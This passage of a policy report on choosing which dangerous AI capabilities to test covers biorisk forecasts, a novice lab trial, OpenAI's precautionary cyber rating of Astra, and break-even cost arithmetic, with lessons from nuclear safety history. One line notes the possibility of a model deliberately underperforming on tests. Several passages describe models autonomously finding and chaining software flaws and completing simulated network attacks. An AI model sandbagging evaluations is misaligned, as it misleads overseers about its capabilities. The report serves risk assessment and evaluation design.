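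In the survey for the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, most participants expected AI to match top virologists only after 2030. The paper reports that OpenAI's o3 model had already done so by April 2025, within months of the survey. Most forecasts were therefore off by at least five years, and an evaluator who had relied on them might have postponed a virology test until well after it was needed.

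The median expert also put the annual risk of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3% in 2028, rising to 1.5% if AI matched the top virologists. Taken at face value, o3's result should have raised the estimate fivefold. Yet when the Institute surveyed a different panel later in 2025, the median estimate for a similar outbreak in 2028 was still 0.3%, even though the new definition also counted outbreaks that caused $1 trillion in damage. The second panel may not have shared the first panel's assumptions, but evaluators should still be cautious about using conditional forecasts like these to decide what to test.

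The second panel predicted the results of the 153-person laboratory trial described earlier, and expected too much from AI. It included 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues compared the panel's predictions with the share of novices who completed all three core tasks. The table also shows what the trial's researchers assumed when they planned it.

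| Median prediction or result | Internet only | Internet and AI models |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
| All 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Planning assumption for the trial | 18.8% | 40.4% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The virologists knew the most about laboratory work, but their forecasts were furthest from the result. They may have underestimated how much of their skill novices lack. But only 17 of them took part, and the differences between the groups were not statistically significant, so this is weak evidence that evaluators should prefer superforecasters to specialists.

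The trial is also weak evidence that AI doesn't help, because only nine of the 153 participants completed the core tasks, four with AI and five without. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* estimates that, with so few successes, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting an effect that doubled the odds of success. Like a short run of failed model tests, a result of "no significant difference" doesn't rule out an effect large enough to matter.

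The more detailed results do suggest some benefit. Of the participants with AI, 68.8% succeeded at growing human cells, compared with 55.3% of those without it, though the difference narrowly missed statistical significance. Participants with AI were also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate stages monitored. Pooling the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. They did this analysis after seeing the main result, so it deserves less weight than a test planned in advance.

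Other findings from the trial help explain why the models did not help more. The models often gave wrong DNA sequences and materials for the DNA assembly task, mistakes that experts would have been better able to spot. Both groups rated YouTube as their most useful resource. The researchers warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst case.

Forecasters in one study underestimated how quickly models would improve on a written test, while those in the other overestimated how much models would help novices in the laboratory. Two studies can't establish a general pattern, but they suggest that evaluators should ask forecasters separately what a model can do, whether people can use it and whether an attack would follow. If asked only about the risk of an AI-enabled attack, forecasters could underestimate the model and overestimate its users, and their answer might look reasonable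 only because the errors cancelled out.

Evaluators should also look at how far forecasters disagree. Before the second panel learned the trial's results, its median estimate of outbreak risk was 0.3%, but the middle half of its estimates ran from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold range. After seeing the results and one another's forecasts, 65 members took a follow-up survey, in which 26 lowered their estimates, 30 left them unchanged and nine raised them. The estimates also moved closer together. The trial results may have persuaded some members, but others may have moved towards the group, so their agreement is not independent evidence that the new estimate is right.

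The panel expected little change if researchers repeated the trial with newer models. After seeing the first results, the median forecaster predicted that 7% of participants with AI would succeed in 2026 and 11% in 2030. Parry and colleagues note that AI's scores on standard tests have risen faster than most forecasters expected in the short term. It is still unknown whether practical laboratory skill will follow.

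### Treating a capability as present until testing rules it out

Evaluators usually treat a model as lacking a capability until a test shows otherwise. A developer can instead apply safeguards as if the model had the capability until there are good grounds to rule it out. This limits the harm from wrongly concluding that the model lacks the capability, which can happen when testing is late or elicitation is weak.

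OpenAI used this approach for the cyber capabilities of Astra in August 2026. Under its *Preparedness Framework*, a model is Critical for cybersecurity if it meets either of two conditions. The first is that it can find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected, real-world critical systems and turn them into working attacks without human help. The second is that, given only a broad goal, it can devise a new strategy against a well-protected target and carry out the whole attack. Both conditions take time to confirm, particularly the first, because it covers many systems.

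OpenAI acted without waiting for that confirmation. On August 7, after only a few days of internal tests and expert assessments, it announced that it could not rule out Critical capability. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* noted that the assessment was preliminary and that OpenAI had not yet classified the model as Critical. OpenAI nevertheless paused work that did not meet its stricter controls and began monitoring the model's reasoning and actions whenever it worked as an agent, including during training.

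By September 1, OpenAI had the evidence to confirm the rating. In tests led by experts, the model had found previously unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and built an attack that could run commands on a computer when the browser opened a file. It had also combined several flaws in an operating system to gain full control from an ordinary user account. If OpenAI had waited for this evidence, the stricter controls would have started 25 days later, when people inside the company were already working with the model.

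OpenAI did not explain how those findings amounted to "many" critical systems, so its conclusion probably still required some extrapolation. AISI's Zero Energy results later independently supported the Critical rating, according to CursDeGuvernare's *2 modele OpenAI au compromis autonom „Zero Energy*. They support the second condition most strongly, because AISI gave the models only a goal and the models worked out the attack themselves, though against a simulated company.

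The precaution has drawbacks even when it proves justified. OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and warned that the model's safety checks would sometimes interrupt legitimate work, including defensive cybersecurity. If Astra had fallen short of the threshold, OpenAI would have delayed the work without preventing the harm it feared. A developer can reasonably accept some false alarms when a missed capability would do far more damage, but repeated false alarms would make the policy harder to defend inside a company competing with others.

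Taken literally, "cannot rule out" would apply to almost every capability, because no finite number of failed tests can prove that a model lacks one. OpenAI applied it more narrowly, reversing the burden of proof only after Astra's strong results raised the possibility that it had the capability. OpenAI gave no probability or test score that triggers this reversal, so another developer could see the same results and decide that it had ruled the capability out.

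A developer could make the rule easier to check by stating in advance what evidence would count. For example, it might treat a capability as present until the upper bound on the model's success rate on a set of decisive tasks falls below 1%. Ten failures on a task would be far too few, but 299 would be enough, provided outside testers agreed that the elicitation was strong and found no sign that the model was deliberately underperforming.

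## When low probability justifies exclusion

Low probability alone doesn't justify leaving a capability off the list. A one-in-a-million chance of a minor fraud isn't worth a day's work, but the same chance of a pandemic may be worth a great deal of work. An evaluator also has to consider how bad the harm would be, how much of it a test could prevent, and how much time and money the test would take.

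### The break-even probability

The simplest way to combine these quantities is to compare the expected benefit of a test with its cost. The test is worth running if

p × L × r > c

Here p is the probability that the harm will occur if nobody runs the test, L is the loss if it does, r is the share of that expected loss that testing would avert, and c is the cost of testing. Dividing both sides by L × r gives the break-even probability, above which the test is worth its cost:

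p > c / (L × r)

Suppose a test costs $500,000, the harm would cause $100 billion in losses, and testing would avert 10% of the expected loss. The test breaks even if the probability of the harm is $500,000 / $10 billion, or 1 in 20,000. An evaluator should therefore run the test if they estimate the probability at 1 in 5,000, but not if they estimate it at 1 in 100,000.

The hardest of these numbers to estimate is often r. Testing averts harm only if the test detects the capability, somebody acts on the result, and the action works. If the chances of these are 50%, 50% and 40%, r is 10%. If the developer would do the same thing whatever the result, whether adding safeguards or releasing the model without them, r is zero. Testing for a capability that everyone already knows the model has will also avert little harm.

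The table shows the break-even probability for a $100 billion harm at three costs. The lowest cost is roughly what AISI would pay for 299 runs of its simulated network attack, and the highest is that of the 153-person laboratory trial.

| Share of loss averted (r) | Test costs $25,000 | Test costs $500,000 | Test costs $1.9 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 in 2,000,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 26,000 |
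| 10% | 1 in 400,000 | 1 in 20,000 | 1 in 5,300 |
| 1% | 1 in 40,000 | 1 in 2,000 | 1 in 530 |
| 0.1% | 1 in 4,000 | 1 in 200 | 1 in 53 |

Raising r tenfold lowers the break-even probability as much as cutting the test's cost tenfold does. Deciding in advance how to respond to a bad result raises r, so a developer that does this can justify testing for less likely harms at the same cost.

The cost of a test should include false alarms. If the $500,000 test has a 5% chance of wrongly delaying a release, and the delay would cost $20 million, false alarms add an expected $1 million. This triples the total cost and raises the break-even probability from 1 in 20,000 to about 1 in 6,700.

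### Choosing tests on a fixed budget

Several tests may each be worth their cost when the developer can't afford all of them. It should then rank them by the expected loss they avert per dollar. In this invented example, each harm would again cost $100 billion:

| Test | Probability of harm | Share averted | Cost | Expected loss averted | Averted per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| W | 1 in 1,000 | 1% | $750,000 | $1 million | $1.33 |
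| X | 1 in 10,000 | 10% | $500,000 | $1 million | $2 |
| Y | 1 in 50,000 | 50% | $250,000 | $1 million | $4 |
| Z | 1 in 100,000 | 10% | $25,000 | $100,000 | $4 |

With $800,000 to spend, the developer should choose X, Y and Z, which together avert $2.1 million in expected losses. This leaves out W, the most likely harm, because testing for it does so little good. If the developer started with W, it would have only enough left for Z, and the two together would avert $1.1 million.

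A limited budget also raises the threshold for every other candidate. A new $500,000 test would have to avert more than $2 per dollar spent to displace X, so with r at 10% its break-even probability doubles to 1 in 10,000. A developer may reasonably exclude a capability on these grounds, but should reconsider if the budget grows, because the reason for the exclusion was a shortage of money.

If skilled staff are scarcer than money, as METR's account of the laboratory trial suggests, the developer should instead rank tests by the loss averted per month of specialist time. An inexpensive test may be a poor choice if it takes up the company's only virologist for three months.

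### When the argument for a low probability may be wrong

The break-even rule is only as good as the estimate of p, and very small estimates have a particular weakness. As Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out, an expert who calculates the probability of a catastrophe is really giving its probability on the assumption that the calculation is sound. Call the catastrophe X, and let A mean that the argument is sound. The argument is either sound or unsound, so the full probability is the sum of the two cases:

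P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

Suppose a report puts the chance of catastrophe at one in a billion. The argument looks solid, so a reader gives it only a 1-in-1,000 chance of being flawed, and thinks that even then the catastrophe would have only a 1-in-1,000 chance of happening. The two terms are

(0.000000001 × 0.999) + (0.001 × 0.001) ≈ 0.000001

The result is just over one in a million, a thousand times the report's figure. Almost all of it comes from the possibility of a flaw, so the result would barely have changed if the report's figure had been one in a trillion.

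A flaw in a report's argument could mean that the true risk is either higher or lower than the report's estimate. But if that estimate is one in a billion, the true risk can be lower by at most one in a billion, and it could be higher by far more. Doubts about the argument should therefore raise the estimate. For the same reason, they should lower an estimate that is very close to 100%.

A 1-in-1,000 chance of a flaw is probably optimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers if all received as much scrutiny as those in the top journals. Many flawed papers would still never be retracted. Even in hospitals, where mistakes can kill, studies suggest that about 1–2% of drug administrations involve a dosing error.

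An argument can fail at three levels, so they divide the probability that it is sound into three factors:

P(A) = P(theory adequate) × P(model adequate | theory adequate) × P(calculations correct)

NASA lost its Mars Climate Orbiter in 1999 because of a calculation error, in which one piece of software used imperial units where another expected metric. Lord Kelvin's estimate of the Earth's age was wrong because the theory behind it was flawed. He calculated 20 to 40 million years from the way the planet loses heat, before anyone knew that radioactive decay was producing more heat inside it. The Earth is more than a hundred times older than his upper figure.

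A striking example of a model's failure is Castle Bravo, the American hydrogen bomb test of March 1954. According to the Nuclear Weapon Archive, its designers expected about 6 megatons and thought 8 was the most it could produce. (Brookings' *Castle Bravo* gives the prediction as 5 to 6.) The bomb produced 15. Fallout reached inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the fishermen died. Ord and colleagues blame the designers for neglecting the "decay" of lithium-7, one of the ingredients of the fuel, but "decay" isn't quite the right word. As The National Interest's *America’s Most Powerful Nuclear Weapon Almost Killed The People Who Helped Build It* explains, neutrons from the explosion turned the lithium-7 into tritium and helium, and the tritium then fused and released far more energy. The designers knew the relevant physics but left this reaction out of their model.

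Physicists at the same laboratory, Los Alamos, had already studied a much worse possibility, that a nuclear explosion could make the nitrogen in the air fuse and set fire to the whole atmosphere. In 1946 they calculated that the burning air would always lose energy faster than the reaction released it, even if they made the most dangerous assumption wherever they were unsure. They concluded that it was unreasonable to expect the reaction to spread, but called for more work because the argument was complex and lacked good experimental support.

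That calculation came a year after the first nuclear test, and it isn't clear how closely it matched the physicists' reasoning before the test. Hans Bethe, who led the theoretical division, later said they had already known that ignition was impossible, according to Discover's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*. Other physicists ruled out ignition again in 1979 with a more thorough analysis.

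Los Alamos was therefore right that a nuclear explosion would not ignite the atmosphere, but it was wrong about the yield of Castle Bravo. Both calculations came from leading experts who knew that mistakes could be deadly. The physicists who studied the atmosphere allowed for uncertain numbers by choosing pessimistic ones, but that would not have helped if they had left out an important reaction, as the designers of Castle Bravo did.

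A flaw in the argument doesn't always mean that the conclusion is wrong. In 1999 physicists estimated that a particle accelerator at Brookhaven, in New York State, had a less than 2 in a billion chance per year of creating a form of matter that could destroy the Earth. They based this partly on the fact that cosmic rays had been causing similar collisions for billions of years without destroying the planets and stars we can see. The argument had about 30 steps, so even a 1-in-10,000 chance of error at each step would give a 0.3% chance of a mistake somewhere. In 2005, after the accelerator had been running for five years, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom found a flaw. People can only observe a planet that has survived, so the Earth's survival is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. When they corrected for this, the estimated risk was even lower, at less than one in a trillion per year.

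An evaluator who uses the formula should therefore estimate separately how likely the assessment is to be flawed and how likely disaster would be if it were. Ord and colleagues admit that people have very little idea what value to give the second quantity, but even rough figures can show when an extremely small probability is meaningless. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that Michelangelo Mangano, a physicist who helped assess the Large Hadron Collider, described the chance of a black-hole disaster there as less than 1 in 10^40. If there is even a 1-in-10,000 chance that the assessment is seriously flawed, nearly all the remaining risk comes from that possibility, and the 1-in-10^40 figure is almost useless as an estimate of the total risk.

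The better defence of the collider is that its published assessment relied on three arguments. Black holes should evaporate almost at once. If they didn't, cosmic rays should already have made equally dangerous ones, unless black holes can shed their electric charge, which current physics suggests they can't. If that argument failed too, any black holes able to consume the Earth within its natural lifetime would already have destroyed stars that astronomers can still see. If two independent arguments each have a 1-in-1,000 chance of being flawed, the chance that both are flawed is one in a million. Two teams that test an AI model with the same tools and prompts don't provide this protection, because they are likely to miss the same things.

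The correction does not always make a test worthwhile. One in a million is still 50 times lower than the break-even probability of 1 in 20,000, so an evaluator could exclude that harm with some confidence. But arguments about what AI models will be able to do are usually much weaker than arguments in physics. Most of the experts surveyed on virology were wrong by at least five years, and ten failed attempts are consistent with a true success rate of up to 26%. Suppose an evaluator's case for excluding a capability has a 1-in-20 chance of being wrong, and the harm has a 1-in-100 chance of occurring if the case is wrong. The probability of harm is then at least 1 in 2,000, ten times the break-even probability, however low the evaluator's original estimate was.

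### How excluded risks add up

A developer may exclude many capabilities, each for a harm that is very unlikely. Suppose it leaves out 200, and each of the harms has an independent 0.1% chance of occurring in a given year. The probability of at least one is

1 − 0.999^200 ≈ 18%

The probability of a disaster over ten years is about 86%. A reviewer who approved the exclusions one at a time could judge each one safe and still expect a disaster in that time.

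The harms may not be independent. For example, a general improvement in planning could make many of them possible at once. The chance that at least one occurs would then be lower than 18%, but several could occur together. The expected number of harms would still be 0.2 a year.

This is a serious objection to a flat probability cut-off, such as those regulators use for nuclear waste repositories. A developer that ignored every harm with less than a 1% chance per year would leave out all 200 harms. Yet if each harm would cost $100 billion and testing would avert 10% of that loss, each test would be worth up to $10 million a year. Testing all 200 at $500,000 each would cost $100 million and avert $2 billion in expected losses.

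The objection is weaker against the break-even rule. If each of the 200 harms had a probability of 1 in 25,000, testing for all of them would still cost $100 million but would avert only $80 million in expected harm. Each test would cost more than the expected harm it averts, however many similar tests the developer could run.

A single measure that covers many of the harms can be worth paying for even though none of the individual tests is. Suppose a team that watches for early signs of all 200 harms costs $5 million a year and averts just 1% of the expected loss. It would avert $8 million, which is more than it costs.

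Probabilities also add up within a single capability. Suppose a criminal gang, a terrorist group and a hostile government could each use the same ability to cause a $100 billion harm, each with a probability of 1 in 40,000. None of these threat models would justify a $500,000 test on its own. Their combined probability of about 1 in 13,000 would, because a single test covers all three. Evaluators should add the scenarios up before comparing the total with the cost, because an analyst who divides a danger into enough scenarios can make each one look negligible.

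### The case against keeping everything possible

Keeping every physically possible danger on the list is impractical, even though small risks add up and experts make mistakes, because the possibilities have no natural end. For example, 100 capabilities, 20 kinds of attacker and 50 kinds of target make 100,000 combinations. Testing each for $500,000 would cost $50 billion, and even thinking about each for an hour would take one analyst more than 50 years.

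Ranking possibilities by expected loss breaks down when the stakes have no upper limit. *Pascal's mugging* (Bostrom, 2009) describes a mugger who has forgotten his gun and asks the philosopher Blaise Pascal to hand over his wallet. The wallet holds 10 livres, worth one happy day to Pascal. The mugger claims to have magical powers and promises 1,000 quadrillion extra happy days in return. Pascal puts the chance of this at 1 in 10 quadrillion, so the promise is worth 100 happy days in expectation, a hundred times the value of the wallet. Because he is committed to maximising expected value, he hands the wallet over.

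A developer could face the problem known as Pascal's mugging. If it valued humanity's entire future at $100 quintillion, a $500,000 test that averted 10% of the loss would break even if the danger had a probability of just 1 in 20 trillion. Nobody can reliably distinguish a danger that unlikely from one a thousand times less likely. Anyone who could describe a way for humanity to die out could then claim part of the testing budget, and the developer could refuse only by claiming more certainty than any argument can justify.

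Ord and colleagues discuss a similar objection to their own method, which is that it might seem to prohibit dropping a pencil because nobody can prove that doing so won't destroy the world. They reply that without a plausible mechanism, not dropping the pencil seems just as likely to destroy the world, so the two possibilities cancel out. Pascal could likewise tell the mugger that some other stranger might reward him just as richly for keeping the wallet. Similarly, if nobody can explain how a capability would lead to a harm, nobody can tell whether testing for it would make the harm more or less likely, and r might as well be zero.

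This is a good reply to a mugger who claims magical powers, but not to every version of the problem. In *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again*, the mugger asks for a drink in a pub and appeals to realistic beliefs about how everyday actions could have a minute chance of affecting humanity's long-term future. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who named the problem in an earlier blog post, *Pascal's Mugging*, wrote that he did not have a satisfactory solution.

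*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) argues that the objection isn't really relevant to AI, because the probabilities of disaster that people claim are far from tiny. That may be true of AI as a whole, but it doesn't follow for every candidate on a list. A 5% chance that AI will cause some catastrophe could come almost entirely from three or four well-known dangers, leaving very little for the thousandth candidate. The harms with a 0.1% annual probability in the previous example are far too likely to count as Pascal's mugging, and a developer should not use that objection as an excuse to ignore them.

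Longer lists also leave less time for each candidate. A review committee with 200 hours can spend ten hours on each of 20 candidates but only six minutes on each of 2,000. Six minutes is enough to reject an idea because it sounds strange or approve one because it sounds familiar, so the longer list could make the committee rely more on first impressions.

Publishing the list can cause harm. A detailed threat model may give a criminal an idea that none had considered. If testing would otherwise avert 10% of the expected loss, publicity that made the harm about 11% more likely would cancel the benefit. This is a reason to keep the details confidential, which a developer can do while still testing for the capability. It could publish only a broad category, or share the threat model only with a government agency.

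### Thinking about possibilities and probabilities

In *Worst Cases*, the sociologist Lee Clarke (2005) defends giving more attention to consequences than to probabilities. He still wants people to estimate probabilities, and in *An Interview with Lee Clarke* he proposes "possibilistic thinking" as a balance to probabilistic thinking. Air passengers are willing to fly because they know that a crash is very unlikely, but they also know what would happen if the plane got into serious trouble at 30,000 feet. Clarke thinks it reasonable to worry about both the probability and the consequences. His later paper, *Possibilistic thinking*, adds that large disasters don't provide enough of a pattern for the usual statistical methods.

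Clarke also points out that people buy life insurance though they will probably not die today, and nobody calls them irrational. But life insurance is a better example of the break-even rule than of thinking in possibilities, because insurers know roughly how many customers will die each year and charge accordingly, and a sensible customer would refuse a policy that cost a hundred times more. Another of his examples, Hurricane Katrina, is more useful as a warning about what people call unlikely. He describes the flooding of New Orleans as predictable and predicted, so the officials who failed to prepare for it could not claim that nobody had foreseen it.

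Cass Sunstein, a legal scholar, worries more about the opposite mistake. *Probability Neglect* (Sunstein, 2002) argues that when people feel strong emotions about a bad outcome, they focus on the outcome and pay too little attention to its probability. Someone who strongly dislikes risk might reasonably pay $100 to remove a 1-in-1,000 chance of losing $900, but someone who would pay the same to remove a 1-in-100,000 chance is hardly considering probability at all. In later experiments, people offered about as much to remove a vividly described cancer risk as to remove one ten times larger.

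Fear can also distort the other numbers in the break-even rule. Sunstein and Zeckhauser (2010), in *Dreadful Possibilities, Neglected Probabilities*, write that people facing a fearsome risk often exaggerate the benefits of preventive measures. An evaluator who is frightened of engineered pandemics might overestimate r as well as p, and run a test that would not change what the developer does.

Neglecting probability can also lead to too little caution. Sunstein notes that people may treat a substantial risk as if it did not exist. They judge a danger partly by how easily they can remember examples, so people on flood plains buy less insurance when there has been no recent flood. AI evaluators may similarly favor testing for dangers that resemble recent incidents or familiar films. They are less likely to be frightened by a model that can manage 10,000 bank accounts, although Meta identified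 this work as one of the main obstacles for large-scale fraudsters.

Sunstein and Clarke disagree less than their different emphases suggest. Sunstein allows that when people can't assign probabilities, they might do well to focus on the worst case. In *Worst-Case Scenarios*, he also recommends reminding people of cases in which things went wrong, because this makes them more likely to protect themselves. Clarke's method is most useful when evaluators are gathering candidates and working out what each could lead to, since imagining a worst case takes very little effort. Sunstein's warning matters more once evaluators start spending money. An evaluator can decide that an improbable capability is worth analysing but not worth a laboratory trial.

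### Cheap checks in place of full tests

A developer can also choose a limited check instead of a full test or exclusion. A specialist might spend two weeks each year reading new research and incident reports on a capability, and try a few simple tasks on each major model. The developer would run a full test only if the specialist found something worrying.

Suppose a cheap check costs $20,000 and averts 2% of the expected loss, while the full test costs $500,000 and averts 10%. For a $100 billion harm, the check is worthwhile if the probability is above 1 in 100,000. Replacing it with the full test would cost another $480,000 and avert another 8%, which is worthwhile only above about 1 in 17,000. A harm with a probability between those figures justifies the check but not the full test. OpenAI could use its research categories for such checks if it set a minimum amount of work for each.

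The example depends on a worrying result leading to action. If the specialist has no authority to order a full test, or the developer has not budgeted for one, the check prevents almost no harm. It would then be worse than openly excluding the capability, because people would believe that somebody was watching for the danger.

The checks must also be frequent enough to catch rapid changes. Claude Mythos Preview failed AISI's simulated attack on an industrial control system in April 2026, and a newer version completed it by May. An annual check could have missed this change. Light monitoring works best for capabilities that develop through visible stages, and much less well for those that could appear suddenly with a new model or a better tool.

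A quick check involves little elicitation, so if the model fails it, the specialist should hold off on raising the estimate but not lower it much.

### The "pure conjecture" rule in US environmental law

American environmental regulators once had to decide which improbable catastrophes government agencies should study. The National Environmental Policy Act requires federal agencies to study the environmental effects of major projects before they go ahead. Regulations issued in 1978 required an agency that lacked important information to carry out a "worst case analysis", which included low-probability catastrophes. The Council on Environmental Quality (1986), the White House body responsible for the regulations, replaced that requirement with a narrower one.

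The new rule, section 1502.22, still covered improbable catastrophes. The Code of Federal Regulations (2012) defined "reasonably foreseeable" effects to include those with catastrophic consequences "even if their probability of occurrence is low", provided the analysis had the support of credible scientific evidence, did not rest on "pure conjecture", and was within the "rule of reason". That legal standard limits agencies to a reasonable amount of analysis.

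An agency also had to obtain missing information unless the overall cost was exorbitant, as the Department of Energy's *CEQ Notice of Final Rulemaking* (2018) summarises. If it could not obtain the information, it had to state what was missing, explain why it was relevant, summarise the existing credible evidence, and evaluate the possible effects using generally accepted scientific methods.

The rule is no longer in force. It still stood in January 2025, renumbered as section 1502.21(d), according to FindLaw's *Incomplete or unavailable information*. That month President Trump ordered the Council on Environmental Quality to propose rescinding all its regulations under the Act. The Council's *Removal of National Environmental Policy Act Implementing Regulations* (2025) removed them from April 11, 2025, and a final rule confirmed this in January 2026. Federal agencies now rely mainly on their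 own procedures, according to the law firm Pillsbury. The Council cited the president's instruction and also concluded that it might lack the authority to issue binding rules, because he had revoked the executive order on which they rested. The removal is therefore not evidence that the provision on improbable catastrophes had worked badly.

The three conditions would exclude the mugger's promise because only his word supports it. They would keep atmospheric ignition because physicists could calculate the effect from known nuclear reactions, even though they expected a reassuring answer. Molecular manufacturing is harder to place, since living cells are credible evidence that it is possible but not that an AI model could soon design it. An agency following the 1986 rule might have dismissed the idea as conjecture or might have written a few pages on the evidence and its gaps.

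Words like "credible" and "reason" leave room for that kind of disagreement, and a reviewer who wants to drop a candidate can always call it conjecture. The rule also wouldn't have helped with a danger nobody had noticed. For example, no one could have credibly analyzed the extra lithium reaction in Castle Bravo until somebody thought to include it.

Even so, AI developers could usefully copy the 1986 rule's duty to seek missing information. An agency that lacked important information had to find it or explain in writing why it could not, and then evaluate the danger as well as the existing evidence allowed. Under OpenAI's criteria, by contrast, a capability can stay off the tracked list indefinitely because there is no clear threat model or good test for it.

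## Accidents that nuclear regulators and operators set aside as too unlikely

The National Environmental Policy Act, the law behind the "pure conjecture" rule, also applies to nuclear power plants. The government has to publish an environmental statement before it licenses a plant, and in the 1970s it based that statement partly on a report from the company seeking the licence. In December 1971 the Atomic Energy Commission, which then regulated the industry, proposed letting both documents leave out the worst accidents. The Commission never formally adopted the proposal, but it and its successor, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), followed the proposal until 1980.

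### Class 9 accidents

The proposal sorted accidents into nine classes. Harold Denton, then head of the NRC's reactor office, reproduced the list in *Accident Considerations Under NEPA*, a draft paper from early 1980.

| Class | Accidents |
|---|---|
| 1 | Trivial incidents |
| 2 | Small releases outside the containment building |
| 3 | Failures in the radioactive waste system, such as a leaking tank |
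| 4 | Radioactive material escaping from the fuel into the cooling water of a boiling-water reactor |
| 5 | Radioactive material reaching both cooling circuits of a pressurised-water reactor |
| 6 | Refuelling accidents, such as dropped fuel |
| 7 | Accidents in handling spent fuel |
| 8 | Accidents the safety systems are designed to withstand, such as a broken cooling pipe |
| 9 | Successive failures worse than the safety systems are designed for |

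Class 8 accidents were the plant's "design basis". Class 9 covered all worse accidents, and people in the industry used "Class 9" loosely to mean an accident in which the reactor core melts.

Companies could leave out Class 1 accidents because the consequences were trivial, and Class 9 accidents because the Atomic Energy Commission considered them so improbable. The Commission accepted that the consequences of Class 9 accidents could be severe, but wrote that their probability was "so small that their environmental risk is extremely low". It relied on multiple physical barriers, quality control, testing and cautious design to keep the probability low. It cited no calculation and gave no figure for the probability, whereas regulators of nuclear waste repositories set a numerical cut-off.

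A company could also omit a Class 8 accident by showing that its risk was as low as a Class 9 accident's. But nobody had calculated the risk of a Class 9 accident, so the company had no definite figure for comparison.

According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Item A-33*, the accident section of an environmental statement typically had a two-page summary and a one-page table of consequences. The table left out Class 9 and covered only airborne radioactive material. The staff made minor adjustments for each plant's power and nearby population, and the section took about one working day to prepare. They noted that these assessments had uniformly found very low risks, which is unsurprising because the assessments omitted the worst accidents.

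The staff did make exceptions, discussing Class 9 accidents for the proposed Clinch River reactor, which had an unusual design, and for a plan to build floating nuclear plants, where a molten core could fall into the water. They looked at the floating plants more closely because the consequences could be worse, not because they thought a core was more likely to melt at sea than on land. That amounts to admitting that a low probability was not enough reason to leave an accident out.

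### Objections before the accident

People who commented on the proposal in 1971 and 1972 pointed out that it contained no analysis showing that Class 9 accidents were improbable enough to ignore. The regulators did not act on the comments for eight years. The Environmental Protection Agency and the Department of the Interior also asked for numerical estimates of Class 9 accidents, though the Environmental Protection Agency agreed to wait for a large study already under way.

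The Union of Concerned Scientists, a campaign group, made the most detailed objection, in a legal brief on the floating plants that quoted internal memos from 1972. In one, the head of reactor licensing, Peter Morris, wrote that it was not yet possible to give Class 9 accidents "technically defensible" probabilities. In another, the adviser Stephen Hanauer wrote that until the new study was finished, the agency could only "wave arms and talk loud". Senior officials wrote these memos only months after the agency had called the probability "so small", though the group chose memos that helped its case.

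Hanauer also wrote in 1975 that regulators had rejected three sites near large populations partly because everyone had very large accidents at the back of their minds. Officials therefore considered Class 9 accidents when they chose sites, while the environmental statements told the public there was no need to discuss them.

The courts mostly sided with the regulators. In a 1975 case, a federal appeals court held that an event can be so improbable that it is "almost totally unworthy of consideration". The Union of Concerned Scientists accepted that principle but noted that the plaintiffs had offered no evidence against the agency's claim. The same court again approved leaving out such accidents on December 26, 1978, for a plant in Florida, according to the Environmental Law Reporter's *Hodder v. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (1979).

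### How the Reactor Safety Study complicated the picture

Earlier estimates of the probability of a severe reactor accident had rested largely on opinion. In 1957, the Atomic Energy Commission polled experts about an accident that could kill 3,400 people and cause $7 billion in property damage. The commission put the probability at around one in a million per reactor per year, but admitted that nobody would ever know the exact figure, according to the American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*.

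The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975) was the first detailed attempt to calculate the risk of reactor accidents. Norman Rasmussen, a professor at MIT, directed about 60 people over three years. They used fault trees, diagrams that trace an accident back to the failures that could combine to cause it. If analysts know how often each valve, pump and power supply fails, they can estimate how often the combination will occur, even if it has never happened.

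The team concluded that a reactor's core would melt about once in 20,000 years of operation, and that most melts would harm few people. It put an individual's chance of dying in a reactor accident at one in 5 billion per year. Although these figures seemed to support the regulators, the study also found that core melts accounted for most of the accident risk, because only melting fuel could release large amounts of radioactivity. The environmental statements left out core melts and therefore covered only the smaller part of the risk.

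The operating record could not confirm the estimate. American commercial reactors of this type had run for about 200 reactor-years without a core melt. By the formula given earlier for a run of failures, the upper bound on the rate of core melts was about 1.5% per reactor per year, 300 times the team's estimate. At that rate, the 100 plants expected by 1980 would have averaged more than one melt a year.

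According to the summary, the probabilities could be too high or too low by a factor of five. A history by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) describes the summary's tone as more confident than the limited data justified. In 1978 an outside review group appointed by the NRC could not tell whether the probabilities were too high or too low, but believed the study had greatly understated the uncertainty. The NRC accepted these findings in January 1979 but continued to omit Class 9 accidents.

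### Three Mile Island and the 1980 policy

On March 28, 1979, a relief valve stuck open at Unit 2 of the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania, and cooling water escaped through it for more than two hours. The President's Commission on the accident found that the control room indicator light showed only that the valve had received a signal to close, and the operators believed it had closed. About half the core melted, but the containment building held and little radioactive material escaped.

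The Three Mile Island accident began with a small leak. The investigators found that the NRC had concentrated on large pipe breaks and paid too little attention to leaks of this size and their probability. The NRC also required licence applicants to analyse only single failures, whereas several things went wrong together in this accident.

The Class 9 omission applied to environmental documents and not to the safety reviews, so it did not cause the accident. Discussing core melts in those documents would probably not have revealed the faulty indicator. But the safety reviews were limited in a similar way, since they concentrated on a fixed set of accidents that the plant could withstand.

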